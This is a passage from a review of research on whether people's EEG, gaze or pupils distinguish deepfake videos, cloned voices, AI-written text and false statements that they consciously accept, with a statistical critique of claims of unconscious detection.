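
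Viewers accepted more deepfakes of people they knew (31.9%) than of the unnamed actors (20.4%), but they also accepted more of the genuine clips (90.4% against 71.8%). Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 for people they knew and 1.4 for the actors. So familiarity mainly made viewers readier to say "yes", much as it did with the celebrity photographs in Kramer's experiment. Arisoy and colleagues acknowledge this shift in criterion.

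The team recorded EEG from nine places on the scalp and kept data from 20 people. Commercial software used the recordings to estimate, for each second, whether a viewer was highly engaged, slightly engaged, distracted or falling asleep. None of these measures differed significantly between real and fake clips, and the strength of the brain rhythms didn't differ consistently either.

### What the look-alikes control for

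Arisoy and colleagues used the look-alikes partly to check that their equipment could detect a difference, since a null result would otherwise be uninformative. The look-alike clips were authentic footage of the wrong person, so a response to them would reflect mismatched identity, not computer manipulation. Engagement did differ between the look-alike clips and the other groups (p = .017, .025 and .04), and the researchers conclude that measurement failure is unlikely to explain their null result.

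That conclusion doesn't follow, because these differences were between groups of clips, not between impostors and the people they resembled. Two of the three involved the "real" clips in the look-alike group. Those were apparently genuine footage of the celebrities, since viewers accepted 98% of them as the named person. The differences might have arisen because some groups of clips were more interesting than others.

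The team found no significant EEG difference between real and fake clips within any group, including the one comparing celebrities with look-alikes. Yet viewers' answers separated the look-alikes from the celebrities almost perfectly, with a d′ of about 3.5. If the EEG measures missed a difference this obvious to viewers, they could easily have missed a response to deepfakes.

The check was also small, since the published percentages imply only seven look-alike clips and seven genuine ones. Look-alikes have none of the blurred edges or odd movements that a face swap can leave, so even a clear response to them would not show that the headset could pick up a response to those flaws.

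The deepfake comparison also used measures averaged over a second or more, which can miss a response that lasts a tenth of a second. The team could not compute ERPs, because viewers set their own pace and nothing in the recording marked exactly when each clip began. They calculated that 20 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. If that means the standard deviation of the within-person differences, as it usually does for this design, 20 people gave them only a little over a 50% chance, and they would have needed about 34 for 80%.

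Arisoy and colleagues argue that if the brain does not respond differently to deepfakes, defences based on reading viewers' perception cannot work "at any level of sensor quality". That follows, but one-second averages from nine electrodes cannot rule out a difference in the brain's response.

### Why the results differ

Arisoy and colleagues do not think their EEG result contradicts FakeET, because their measures could not have detected a response as brief as the one at 1.3 seconds. FakeET's viewers also had to decide whether each clip was real, which may have made them monitor for errors in a way that a question about identity would not. As for gaze, FakeET's clips showed wider scenes that viewers could explore, while the clips in Arisoy and colleagues' study showed only heads and shoulders.

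These explanations are reasonable, but they depend on FakeET's EEG effect being real, and the evidence for it is weak. Perhaps neither experiment measured a response to fakeness. A conference abstract, *EEG Evidence for Differentiating Deepfake and Human Speakers*, gives some support to the idea that brief responses matter. It reports that two early ERP components, the P1 and the N170, differed between deepfake and human speakers, depending on scalp area and the story's emotion. But the P1 peaks about a tenth of a second after a picture appears and is sensitive to contrast and brightness, so the cause could be a simple visual difference.

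### Does gaze follow the fake or the verdict?

In Arisoy's experiment, as with the EEG, viewers' eye movements did not differ significantly between real and fake clips, but they did differ with viewers' answers. Fixations were longer on clips that viewers rejected than on clips they accepted, both for fakes (p = .003) and for genuine clips (p = .007). Extra viewing time cannot explain the result for fakes, because viewers answered faster on the ones they rejected.

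Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, found something similar with clips that showed no identifiable people. They took 40 real clips of events such as a match being lowered into water, and generated a counterpart to each with Google's Veo 3.1. Forty participants watched 20 five-second clips and described what happened, then watched another 20 and said which were AI-generated. Each person saw only one version of each scene. Participants were right 66% of the time, a d′ of about 0.85.

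Gaze did not differ significantly between real and AI-generated clips in either task. But when people were looking for fakes, they made more fixations on the AI clips they judged real than on those they identified as fake. Together with Arisoy's result, this suggests that people keep scanning a clip until something looks wrong, then look longer at one place.

Shi and colleagues suggest that FakeET's gaze differences may also have come from viewers' judgments. Suppose viewers make 50 fixations on every clip they call real and 40 on every clip they call fake, and that they judge 75% of each kind correctly. Real clips would then average 47.5 fixations and fakes 42.5, even though gaze would contain no information beyond the viewers' answers. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare real and fake clips that received the same answer. Gupta and colleagues recorded the answers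 along with the gaze, so they could make this comparison without new data.

Viewers' verdicts may not fully explain their fixations, though. Arisoy and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations between the fakes that viewers judged fake and the genuine clips they judged genuine. If only the verdict mattered, fixations should have been longer on the clips judged fake. The sample may have been too small to show this difference, or fixations may depend on both the clip and the verdict.

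It is also unclear whether people's judgment of a video affects where they look or the reverse. Another version of Shi's paper is titled *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, but gaze could equally drive the judgment. In one AI clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who thought the clip was real had looked more at places away from the tennis ball, which may be why they were fooled.

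*Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025) found no gaze difference, even though viewers were searching for deepfakes. Thirty-two people wearing eye-tracking glasses judged ten clips, knowing that half were fake, and were right 65% of the time. The number and length of their fixations on the eyes, mouth and body did not differ between real and fake clips, or between right and wrong answers. The design improves on FakeET's because half the viewers saw the real version of each clip and half saw the deepfake, so differences in the scenes could not produce a difference in gaze. But each person saw only five clips of each kind, and the team did not measure the scatter or total path of the gaze, which differed in FakeET.

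Holmes and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found gaze differences because viewers in those studies did not know about the deepfakes, whereas viewers in their own study searched every clip in the same deliberate way. This explanation doesn't fit FakeET, whose viewers had to answer "real or fake" after every clip.

| Study | What viewers had to do | Gaze on real and fake clips | Gaze and viewers' answers |
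|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, 40 people | Say whether each clip was real or fake | More fixations and longer paths on real clips | Not separated |
| Holmes and colleagues, 32 people | Say whether each clip was real or fake | No difference | No difference between right and wrong answers |
| Shi and colleagues, 40 people | Describe clips, then judge others as real or AI | No difference in eye movements | More fixations on AI clips judged real |
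| Arisoy and colleagues, 24 people | Say whether the speaker was the named person | No difference | Longer fixations on rejected clips |

### Unsuspecting viewers and familiar colleagues

The best support for the idea that awareness matters comes from research at the Technical University of Braunschweig. In *Towards Understanding Perceptual Differences between Genuine and Face-Swapped Videos*, Wöhler, Zembaty and colleagues (2021) found that people's gaze differs between genuine and face-swapped videos. According to Holmes and colleagues, viewers of high-quality swaps looked less at the eyes and more at other parts of the face.

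Wöhler (2023) adds in a doctoral thesis that viewers did not suspect face swapping, and suggests that they may have perceived some differences only subconsciously. This is close to implicit detection, since their gaze differed even though they took the videos for genuine. But Wöhler also writes that viewers could report visible flaws, which they usually blamed on poor video quality. Their eyes may have gone to flaws that they consciously noticed but misinterpreted.

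*EEG-Based Analysis of the Impact of Familiarity* (Tauscher, Castillo and colleagues, 2021) reports a study from the same university of viewers who knew some of the people on screen. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body and keeps the second person's movements, so someone who knows either of them might sense a mismatch. Five people watched ten genuine clips and ten face swaps, some of which featured co-workers they had known for more than two years. A classifier could tell swaps from genuine clips when the viewer knew at least one of the two people in the swap. The early ERP components were strongest when a swap combined a familiar person with a stranger.

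The condition that combined familiar people with strangers had only two genuine clips and two swaps, and each viewer saw each clip ten times. With so few clips, the classifier may have learned to identify individual clips rather than detect the swaps. If one clip was brighter or its actor moved more, that alone could have changed the EEG. Tauscher and colleagues tested the classifier on new showings but do not describe testing it on new clips, whereas Moshel and colleagues did test theirs on new faces. Five people are also too few to show whether personal familiarity helps in general.

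Knowing the language spoken in a video may also help people spot deepfakes. In *Exploring Neurophysiological Responses to Cross-Cultural Deepfake Videos*, ten people judged clips while researchers recorded their EEG. They were better at telling real clips from deepfakes when they knew the language, but this result is based on their answers and doesn't show that their brains detected anything they missed.

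### Still images, pupils and skin

Gaze research on still images is just as mixed. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies with 778 participants and found no gaze pattern that held across different kinds of AI-generated material. Ten of the studies were mainly about still images, and only two were about deepfake video (FakeET and the study by Holmes and colleagues).

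In one study in the review, viewers concentrated their gaze more on AI-edited pictures than on the originals. In another, fixations were about 20 milliseconds longer on AI images than on photographs, but most other measures did not differ. With faces, *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024) found that viewers tended instead to spend more effort on photographs than on StyleGAN3 images. *Can you tell real from fake face images?* found no reliable difference in how long people freely viewed real and GAN-made faces, according to the review. The task, and whether people had been told to expect synthetic faces, affected gaze more consistently than whether the faces were real.

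The viewer's belief seems to matter for still images too. In Zhou and Kawabata's study of landscape paintings, also covered in the review, people looked longer at the paintings they believed were human-made. Whether a human or an AI had actually made the painting had no effect on viewing time.

There is much less evidence on pupils. Shi and colleagues found larger pupils for AI-generated clips than for real ones while people were looking for fakes (p < .05), but they did not control the brightness of the clips. For real clips, pupils were smaller when people judged whether the clips were fake than when they watched to describe them. So if pupil size reflects effort here, looking for fakes took less effort than preparing a description. Resulbegoviq and colleagues found few other pupil studies. One compared photographs of faces with AI-made characters and found larger pupils only for certain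 combinations of image style and the character's age.

Researchers have rarely tested other bodily responses to synthetic images or video. The eye tracker in Arisoy's experiment could also record heart rate and skin conductance, but the main paper reports no results for either. Almost no studies appear to have compared these responses to real and synthetic video, so it is unknown whether they differ when viewers accept a deepfake as real.

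## Do readers' brains or eyes register AI-written or false text that readers accept?

A cloned voice on the phone is deceptive in itself, because the person it imitates is not speaking. With text, whether AI wrote it and whether it is true are separate questions, because both language models and people can write accurate or false summaries. Someone who checks a model's answers usually knows that AI wrote them and needs to find the errors.

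There is much less evidence about AI-written or false text than about voices and faces. The evidence on AI-written text consists of one EEG experiment with a serious flaw and a computer prediction of how long people would take to read. For false text, two EEG experiments used news and one used errors by an AI model. Older research examined misleading sentences that people wrote for the purpose.

### Surprisal and the N400

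Readers anticipate what comes next, and they slow down at words they did not expect. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word given context)

Here P is the probability of the word given the words before it. A word with a probability of 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.02 has 5.6 bits. Researchers usually take these probabilities from a language model, as a stand-in for the reader's expectations. Words with higher surprisal generally take longer to read, as Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*.

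Unexpected words also increase the N400, a negative ERP component that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In *Event-related brain potentials to grammatical errors and semantic anomalies* (1983), words that made no sense in a passage produced a large N400, while grammatical errors produced smaller and less consistent responses. Even when words make sense, the N400 grows with their surprisal.

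A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its text should have low surprisal on average. People should therefore read it smoothly, with small N400s and no sign that they noticed a problem. The same should be true of many of a model's factual errors, where the model chose the wrong word because it was likely in context. Suppose a reader who is unsure of Australia's capital expects "Sydney" with a probability of 0.4 and "Canberra" with a probability of 0.3. The wrong answer has a surprisal of 1.3 bits and the right one 1.7, so the right answer should produce a slightly larger N400.

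### Does AI-written text read differently?

Cekini and colleagues tested part of this prediction without any readers. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles in its own words while keeping the facts. The model refused four, leaving 496 rewrites. They then trained a neural network on eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word, and applied it to both versions of each article.

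Surprisal was 6.5% lower in the rewrites, as expected, but the predicted reading time per word was slightly higher, at 233.4 milliseconds compared with 229.9. The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which take more time to read. The rewrites were also about 3% shorter overall, so the predicted time to read a whole article fell by about 1%.

A rough calculation shows why lower surprisal might make so little difference. If human text averages 6 bits of surprisal per word and each bit adds 4 milliseconds of reading time, a 6.5% reduction is about 0.4 bits, which saves about 1.6 milliseconds per word. A small increase in word length could easily cancel that.

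The predicted difference of 3.5 milliseconds is also much smaller than the network's average error, which was 15 to 16 milliseconds per word on new texts. Random errors would largely average out over 496 pairs, but a consistent error on AI text would not. The network was trained only on data from people reading *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedic texts, so its accuracy in predicting reading times for AI prose is unknown. Cekini and colleagues say they knew of no earlier work that had systematically compared reading times for human texts and AI rewrites.

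Other experiments don't fill this gap. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) tracked the eyes of native and second-language readers of English as they read stories that the language model Llama 3.2 had been steered to make easier or harder to read. It therefore tested style rather than authorship. The paired-brain experiment by Hu and colleagues compared human and AI texts, but the human texts always came first, as did the human sounds and pictures.

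Even if AI text feels smoother, readers may wrongly take that as a sign that a human wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people compared pairs of texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. Yet they tended to assume the more readable text was the human one, especially if they had received no feedback on earlier answers. A brain or eye signal that reflected ease of reading could therefore match the reader's mistaken judgment, much as StyleGAN's faces may produce stronger responses because they seem familiar.

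### Fake news

Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena (2022), in *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News*, looked for a brain response to fake news. Nineteen people wore an EEG headset while reading 40 articles for 30 seconds each, and said after each one whether it was real. They were right 53% of the time, a d′ of about 0.15.

The team compared the strength of eight frequency bands and the "attention" and "meditation" scores that the headset maker's software calculates. Only one of these ten measures differed between real and fake news (p = .049), and that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. Seven classifiers that used all the EEG features had F-measures between 0.31 and 0.47. When the team searched for the most useful features, the best score rose to 0.61, but such a search tends to inflate the result. The dataset also seems to have had only 38 examples, one real-news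 and one fake-news example per person. With so few, guessing would score at least 61% about one time in eight.

Arisoy and colleagues attribute people's susceptibility to fake news to "the limits of human biology", although they acknowledge that other methods might find a difference. Their own method was very unlikely to find one, because they used a consumer headset with a single sensor and averaged its readings over the full 30 seconds. A 300-millisecond response to a false word would occupy only 1% of that time. As a check, they showed that "attention" was higher during reading than during two-second rests, but a headset that detects that difference could still miss a brief reaction to a word.

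Some of the "fake" articles may also have been accurate, because the researchers counted every article from a website on a list of unreliable outlets as fake. Readers also had no way to check the claims. Someone's brain can respond to a statement's falsehood only if that person has information that contradicts it, so these readers' brains may have shown no difference because the readers did not know the facts.

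Prior opinion can also affect EEG signals. The review *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* describes a 2019 experiment by Moravec and colleagues, in which 83 students judged 50 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. The students were no more likely to believe true headlines than false ones, and their EEG suggested that they paid more attention to headlines that agreed with their views. A system that used this attention as a sign of truth or falsehood would sort headlines by whether they matched the reader's politics.

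### Errors in AI-written descriptions

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG from 27 people who looked at a photograph for six seconds and then read a sentence about it, one word at a time. The sentences came from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that describes images. For each of 60 photographs, the researchers chose one accurate sentence and one with a hallucination, a fluent but false statement such as a wrong object or number. The photograph gave participants the evidence they needed to spot each error, and they judged correctly 84% of the time whether the sentence matched it.

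The team then separated the hallucinated words that participants had caught from those they had missed. Caught hallucinations produced larger responses than accurate words in all four time windows, which ran from 50 to 750 milliseconds. Missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from accurate words in any window in any of seven scalp regions, even before correction for multiple testing.

Classifiers trained on each participant's own EEG distinguished hallucinations the participant caught from accurate words with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the type of classifier. For hallucinations the participant missed, the AUC was 0.49 to 0.57 across all the tests, which is close to chance.

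This compares false items that people accepted with genuine items that the same people accepted, which the voice and face experiments did not do. It suggests that the EEG adds nothing when a reader misses an error. The scores of 0.91 to 0.94 are not evidence of hidden knowledge either, because the researchers kept only hallucinations that participants caught and accurate words that they accepted. The participants' own answers therefore separated the two perfectly.

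However, the null result for missed errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The published accuracy rates imply that each person missed only about seven hallucinated sentences and caught about 53. If the voltage varies between trials with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, the average for the missed sentences has a standard error of 3.8 microvolts, compared with 1.4 for the caught ones. Zhu and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.46 standard deviations, and conclude that no medium or large effect exists. The usual two-sided calculation for 27 people puts the effect detectable with that chance at 0.56 standard deviations, and the study would still miss an effect of that size one time in five.

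The classifier's failure is even less informative, because it also failed to distinguish caught hallucinations from missed ones (AUC between 0.46 and 0.55). That should have been fairly easy if caught hallucinations produce a distinctive response and missed ones don't. In both failed comparisons, the classifiers assigned most words to the larger group, which suggests that they had too few missed hallucinations to learn from.

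Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may still "subconsciously register" the errors they miss, because the N400 did not differ significantly between caught and missed hallucinations. But that difference narrowly missed significance in five of the seven regions (p = .057 after correction), and missed hallucinations did not differ from accurate words either. The data are therefore at least as consistent with missed errors producing no N400 effect.

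Attention may explain some of the results. Responses to caught and missed errors already differed between 50 and 120 milliseconds after the word appeared, which is probably too early for a reader to have compared the word's meaning with the photograph. People may have paid more attention on some trials, which would produce both a stronger early response and a correct answer. In that case, some missed errors were words that people barely read, rather than claims they considered and accepted.

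### The Moses illusion

Many people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although they know the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, in which people gave the expected wrong answer to 52% of such questions despite knowing the relevant facts. The rate was still 26.5% when the wrong name came at the start of a true-or-false statement.

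These sentences allow a direct test of whether the brain registers an error that the reader misses, because the reader knows enough to catch it. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) describes a common view that people who answer wrongly are not sensitive to their mistake.

Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, used sentences such as "After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" They found no evidence that readers unconsciously detected the errors they missed. These subtle errors produced no N400 effect even when readers caught them, although obvious errors did. The researchers conclude that people who miss such an error have not used the relevant part of the word's meaning at all.

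*Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (Bohan, 2007), a thesis by a member of the same team, gives detailed figures from one such experiment. Twenty-seven people read short stories whose second sentence appeared one word at a time. In one story, either a union or the government rejects a pay offer. The government version makes no sense because the government would be the one making the offer. Readers caught 73% of these subtle errors and 98% of obvious ones, such as washing a floor with mud. The table shows the average voltage along the middle of the scalp after the critical word.

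| Kind of word | 300–500 ms | 500–900 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.8 µV | 6.7 µV |
| Subtle error, caught | 4.9 µV | 8.3 µV |
| Subtle error, missed | 3.2 µV | 5.0 µV |
| Obvious error | 2.6 µV | 9.5 µV |

Because the N400 is negative, a lower voltage in the first window means a larger N400. Obvious errors lowered the voltage in that window by 2.2 microvolts. Subtle errors that readers caught left it unchanged but raised the later voltage, an effect that researchers often link to mentally rereading or rechecking a sentence. Errors that readers missed lowered the early voltage by 1.6 microvolts, which looks like a sign of hidden detection. The overall difference between missed errors and correct words fell just short of significance, but it was significantly larger at the front and centre of the head than at the back.

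Bohan doubted that this was an N400 because it was stronger towards the front of the head, while an N400 is usually strongest over the centre and back. That objection isn't very convincing, since the response to obvious errors in the same experiment was also stronger towards the front. A better reason for doubt is that the laboratory didn't find this effect when it repeated the experiment with spoken stories, although the other results were similar. Each person also missed only about 24 errors, while Bohan gives 40 trials per condition as the ideal. And readers may have been unsure of their answers, and earlier research had linked such uncertainty to a more negative voltage.

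Whether caught errors produce a larger N400 also depends on the language. *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing* reports a German version of the air-crash experiment, in which subtle errors that listeners caught did produce a larger N400 than correct words. Two further experiments confirmed the difference between German and English. A missing N400 therefore doesn't prove that an error went unnoticed, at least in English. The German result is more useful for finding hidden detection, because the N400 was also larger for caught errors than for missed ones. The two should not have differed if listeners' brains had registered both kinds of error equally.

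### Responses that come later

The best evidence that the brain registers errors readers miss comes from a master's thesis at the University of Lisbon, which measured brain activity after readers answered rather than after they saw the misleading word. Soares (2015), in *A monitorização no processamento de frases*, had 33 students judge 150 sentences as true or false. Fifty of the sentences were semantic illusions that volunteers in a pilot study had often missed despite knowing the facts, so the experiment should have produced many missed errors.

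Soares measured the error-related negativity, the dip in voltage that FakeET also reported, and found it was larger after missed illusions than after any other sentences. In the thesis, Soares interprets this as a sign that the brain's monitoring system detected the error even though the person's answer did not show it. Soares, Jerónimo and Raposo (2018) presented *Better later than never*, on the same question, at a conference.

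But a wrong answer doesn't always mean the person failed to notice the error. Participants had at most 4.5 seconds to read each sentence and respond, and the instructions encouraged speed. Someone who pressed "true" and realised the mistake a moment later would still count as having missed the illusion, and an error-related negativity would normally appear in that case. Participants also took longer over the illusions, so the brain response might reflect doubt about a difficult sentence. Letting people correct their answers and rate their confidence would help separate these explanations from hidden detection.

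According to Soares, an earlier fMRI study by Raposo and Marques (2013) linked semantic illusions to more activity in parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and successful detection to more activity in prefrontal cortex. The extra parietal activity could mean that the brain had registered that something was wrong, or just that the sentences took more effort.

Eye movements also hint that readers may register errors they miss. Bohan found that eye movements were severely disrupted when readers caught an error, but showed only weak signs of disruption when they missed one. In a later eye-tracking experiment with true and false statements, however, both caught and missed errors caused difficulty later in the text. This later difficulty could come from a conflict the reader was never aware of, or from a vague unease the reader noticed and dismissed.

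These semantic illusions were all short sentences that researchers designed to mislead people who knew the facts. Readers of AI-written text often don't know the facts, and the errors may be scattered through several pages. Of the experiments on false text, only Zhu and colleagues' used errors made by a language model, and its readers had just seen the photograph that revealed the errors.

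## Does a brain difference show that the brain knows more than the person reports?

A brain difference does not by itself show that the brain knows more than the person reports. The usual argument is that the brain detects fakes better than the person does, because people's answers are close to chance while their average brain response to synthetic items differs significantly from their response to real ones. The University of Milano-Bicocca, for example, announced that the brain "continues to distinguish" synthetic faces that people cannot recognise as artificial. In The Star's *AI-generated fake voices becoming increasingly hard to detect* (2026), Xiangbin Teng, who led the Mandarin voice experiment, said that the auditory system seems to start picking up differences "even if people can't reliably turn that into a behavioural decision yet".

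This argument compares how often people judge single items correctly with whether their average brain responses to real and synthetic items differ. With enough trials, those averages can differ clearly even though each trial carries almost no information about which kind of item the person saw. To support the conclusion, researchers need to find an indirect task advantage, which means that the implicit signal separates real from synthetic items better than the person's own answers do.

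Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, illustrate this problem using the weights of newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average, but weights vary so much that someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight would be right only about 55% of the time, a d′ of 0.25. If the same person instead wrote down the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, and a researcher compared the averages, the t value (the difference divided by its standard error) would be nearly 10. Anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. The guesses and the written weights rest on the same information, yet by the usual argument this person would have an unconscious ability to tell boys from girls.

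### Unconscious lie detection

Psychologists have already had this dispute about lie detection. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014) showed people videos of suspects in a mock crime. Half of the suspects had taken a $100 bill from a bookshelf, and all the suspects denied taking it. When asked who was lying, participants were right 49.6% of the time.

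In the indirect task, a suspect's face appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to notice it. They then classified a clearly visible word, such as "honest" or "deceitful", as related to truth or lies. They were slightly faster when the word matched whether the suspect had lied or told the truth. The researchers concluded that indirect measures of lie detection are "significantly more accurate than direct measures", and news outlets ran headlines advising people to trust their instincts.

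In *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, Franz and von Luxburg (2014) used the team's published data to check how well the reaction times identified liars. They labelled each trial as a match between face and word if it was faster than that person's median, and as a mismatch if it was slower. These labels were right 50.6% of the time. When they learned a cut-off from half of each person's trials and tested it on the other half, accuracy was 49.3%. Even choosing the best cut-off for each person after seeing all the data, which exaggerates accuracy, gave only 53.7%.

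Responses to matching words were 4.4 milliseconds faster on average, but each person's reaction times had a standard deviation of 146.5 milliseconds across trials, so the d′ for a single trial was about 0.03. The difference was significant (p = .03) only because 66 people each completed about 180 trials of each kind.

The original team declined to write a rebuttal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, they hoped that "methodological and mathematical experts" would refine the methods for such comparisons. Two of them returned to the subject in ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?* The paper accepts that the effects were "modest in size" but still defends nonconscious lie detection. It argues that calling someone a liar is socially risky, so the mind registers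 a lie as a threat but mostly keeps this out of awareness until being deceived would do more harm than showing distrust.

Their evidence includes studies in which people's skin temperature dropped as they watched liars, and one in which people felt less comfortable after a friend lied to them, although their explicit judgments were at chance. These are also differences between averages, and the article does not report how accurately skin temperature or discomfort would identify a single lie. These findings do not yet show an indirect task advantage, though the theory could be right.

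The direct score in the 2014 study was also unusually low. Street and Vadillo (2016), in *Can the unconscious boost lie detection accuracy?*, report Levine and Bond's criticism that these participants did markedly worse than people in similar studies, where accuracy averages about 54%. A mediocre indirect score can look impressive next to an unusually poor direct one. Deepfake studies carry the same risk because people's scores vary so much between generators and image sets.

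### Putting both measures on one scale

Meyen and colleagues turned this reanalysis into a general method. A researcher who has the data from every trial splits each person's reaction times or brain responses at their median, counts hits and false alarms as if the two halves were answers, and calculates d′. The researcher then tests whether this d′ is higher than the d′ of the person's actual answers.

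Most older studies published only a t value, but that is enough for an estimate. Suppose that N people each complete M trials of each kind, and measure everything in units of the standard deviation of a single trial. The difference between one person's two averages then has a variance of 2/M, and the average of that difference over N people has a variance of 2/(N·M). The t value is the observed difference divided by the square root of this variance, so multiplying t by the same square root recovers the difference for a single trial:

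d′ ≈ t √(2/(N·M))

This assumes that the effect is equally large in everyone. If people differ, their differences add to the variance, and the estimate becomes

d′ ≈ t √((q² + 2/M)/N)

where q² is the variance of the true effect between people, in the same units. Meyen and colleagues also apply a small correction for the number of people. They set q² to 0.0225, the largest value they considered plausible, which raises the indirect score and makes an advantage easier to find. For the lie-detection study, the simpler formula gives a d′ of 0.03 and an accuracy of 50.6%, the same as the median split of the individual trials.

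They applied the method to 15 influential studies of unconscious priming, in which a hidden stimulus affects the response to a visible one. The studies had claimed an indirect advantage in 44 comparisons. The reanalysis found a significant advantage in 8 of them, no significant difference in 35, and a significant difference in the opposite direction in 1. No study showed an advantage in every condition where it had claimed one.

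The team also repeated one of the best-known experiments, published by Dehaene and colleagues in 1998. Twenty-four people saw a number for 42 milliseconds, hidden between strings of random letters, followed by a clearly visible number. When they judged whether the hidden number was above or below five, their d′ was 0.26. When they judged the visible number instead, their reaction times distinguished trials where the two numbers matched from trials where they didn't, with a d′ of 0.25. In the original experiment, only six or seven people did the direct tasks, too few to reliably distinguish such a low score from chance. In simulations of an experiment that size, with a true d′ of 0.25 for both measures, the usual argument led to the false conclusion that there was an indirect advantage 48.6% of the time.

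*Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) reports three more experiments with hidden numbers, two of which varied the numbers' contrast and duration. Reaction times were never more sensitive than people's answers, and were less sensitive when the numbers were easy to see.

The 35 non-significant comparisons don't prove that the two measures were equally sensitive. In an experiment the size of the 1998 one, the method would detect a true advantage of 0.25 only 46% of the time. Meyen and colleagues name two studies with good evidence for an advantage, one using coloured stimuli and the other geometric shapes. So an indirect advantage seems possible, but most of the studies that claimed one had not shown it.

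### What a t value of 4 means for one trial

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose that 30 people each hear 99 human and 99 cloned sentences, and that some EEG measure differs between the two with a t value of 4. That is a very clear result, with a p value below .001. If the effect is equally large in everyone, then

d′ ≈ 4 × √(2/(30 × 99)) ≈ 0.10

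Someone with no bias toward either answer, judging equal numbers of each kind of sentence, would be right on a proportion Φ(d′/2) of trials, where Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below x. Here Φ(0.05) is 0.52, so a signal with p < .001 would classify 52% of sentences correctly. Assuming as much variation between people as Meyen and colleagues do raises d′ to about 0.15 and accuracy to 53%.

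With 120 people instead of 30, the same d′ would produce a t value of 8, but the measure would still classify only 52% of sentences correctly.

The formula applies to measures that give one number per trial, such as the voltage at one electrode. A classifier that combines many electrodes and time points may do better, so if a team reports its accuracy on new trials, that is a better guide than the formula.

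### The deepfake experiments on the same scale

The table shows the main voice and face results converted in this way. Percentages for people's answers assume no bias and equal numbers of real and synthetic items. Where people scored below chance, the table shows the score they would have had with their two answers swapped.

| Experiment | People's answers | Brain measure |
|---|---|---|
| Moshel and colleagues, realistic fakes | d′ of 0.17 if swapped (53%) | 52.1% at best, d′ of 0.11 |
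| Moshel and colleagues, unrealistic fakes | d′ of 0.48 (59%) | About 53% at best, d′ of 0.15 |
| Proverbio and Dosaikina, P300 | d′ of 0.13 if swapped (53%) | d′ of 0.09 to 0.16 (52–53%) |
| Yang and colleagues, before training | d′ of 0.38 (58%) | Decoding at chance |
| Yang and colleagues, after training | d′ of 0.54 (61%) | Decoding at chance |
| Neupane and colleagues, imitated voices | d′ of about 0.7 (64%) | Classifiers at chance |

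None of these experiments shows an indirect task advantage. In the Sydney study of realistic fakes, the judges' answers contained about as much information as the EEG did. The judges' d′ had a standard error of 0.06, so we can't say that they did better than the classifier either.

This comparison is rough because the judges and the people whose EEG was recorded were different groups. The judges also saw each face for longer and were looking for fakes, which probably put the EEG at a disadvantage.

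Other parts of the design favoured the EEG. The 52.1% is the highest point on a curve of accuracy over time, so chance probably inflated it. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each student, using the correct labels. These classifiers could succeed even if synthetic faces raised the voltage in one student and lowered it in another, whereas averaging the judges' scores cancels opposite tendencies. If half the judges had a d′ of +0.5 and the other half −0.5, their average would be zero even though every judge could tell the two kinds of face apart.

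The P300 difference in the Milan study corresponds to a t value of 4.7 from 26 people and 220 faces of each kind. This gives a d′ of 0.09, or 0.16 with the more generous allowance for differences between people. The d′ would be a little higher if the team discarded many trials because of blinks and movements. A small p value doesn't mean that a difference is large. In the same recordings, the N170 peaked at 193 milliseconds for synthetic faces and 194 for photographs (p = .0005), although the equipment took a measurement only about every two milliseconds.

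Yang and colleagues' experiment allows the fairest comparison, since the answers and the brain recordings come from the same people on the same trials. Before training, the listeners outperformed the decoder. They did worst at telling human voices from the fine-tuned clones, with a d′ of 0.27. A single EEG measure in an experiment of this size would need a t value of about 10 to match even that, or about 7 with the generous allowance.

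The difference in temporal response functions that appeared after training is harder to convert, because the published test combines three kinds of speech and many electrodes and delays. But the public recordings would allow a direct test. For each listener, researchers could estimate one response curve from human sentences and another from clones, then check which curve better predicts the EEG for a sentence left out of both estimates. They could then compare this method's accuracy with that of the listener's own answers to the same sentences.

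The abstract by Dixon and colleagues and the preprint *Human brains implicitly and rapidly distinguish AI from human voices* do not provide enough information for this comparison.

### When people swap the labels

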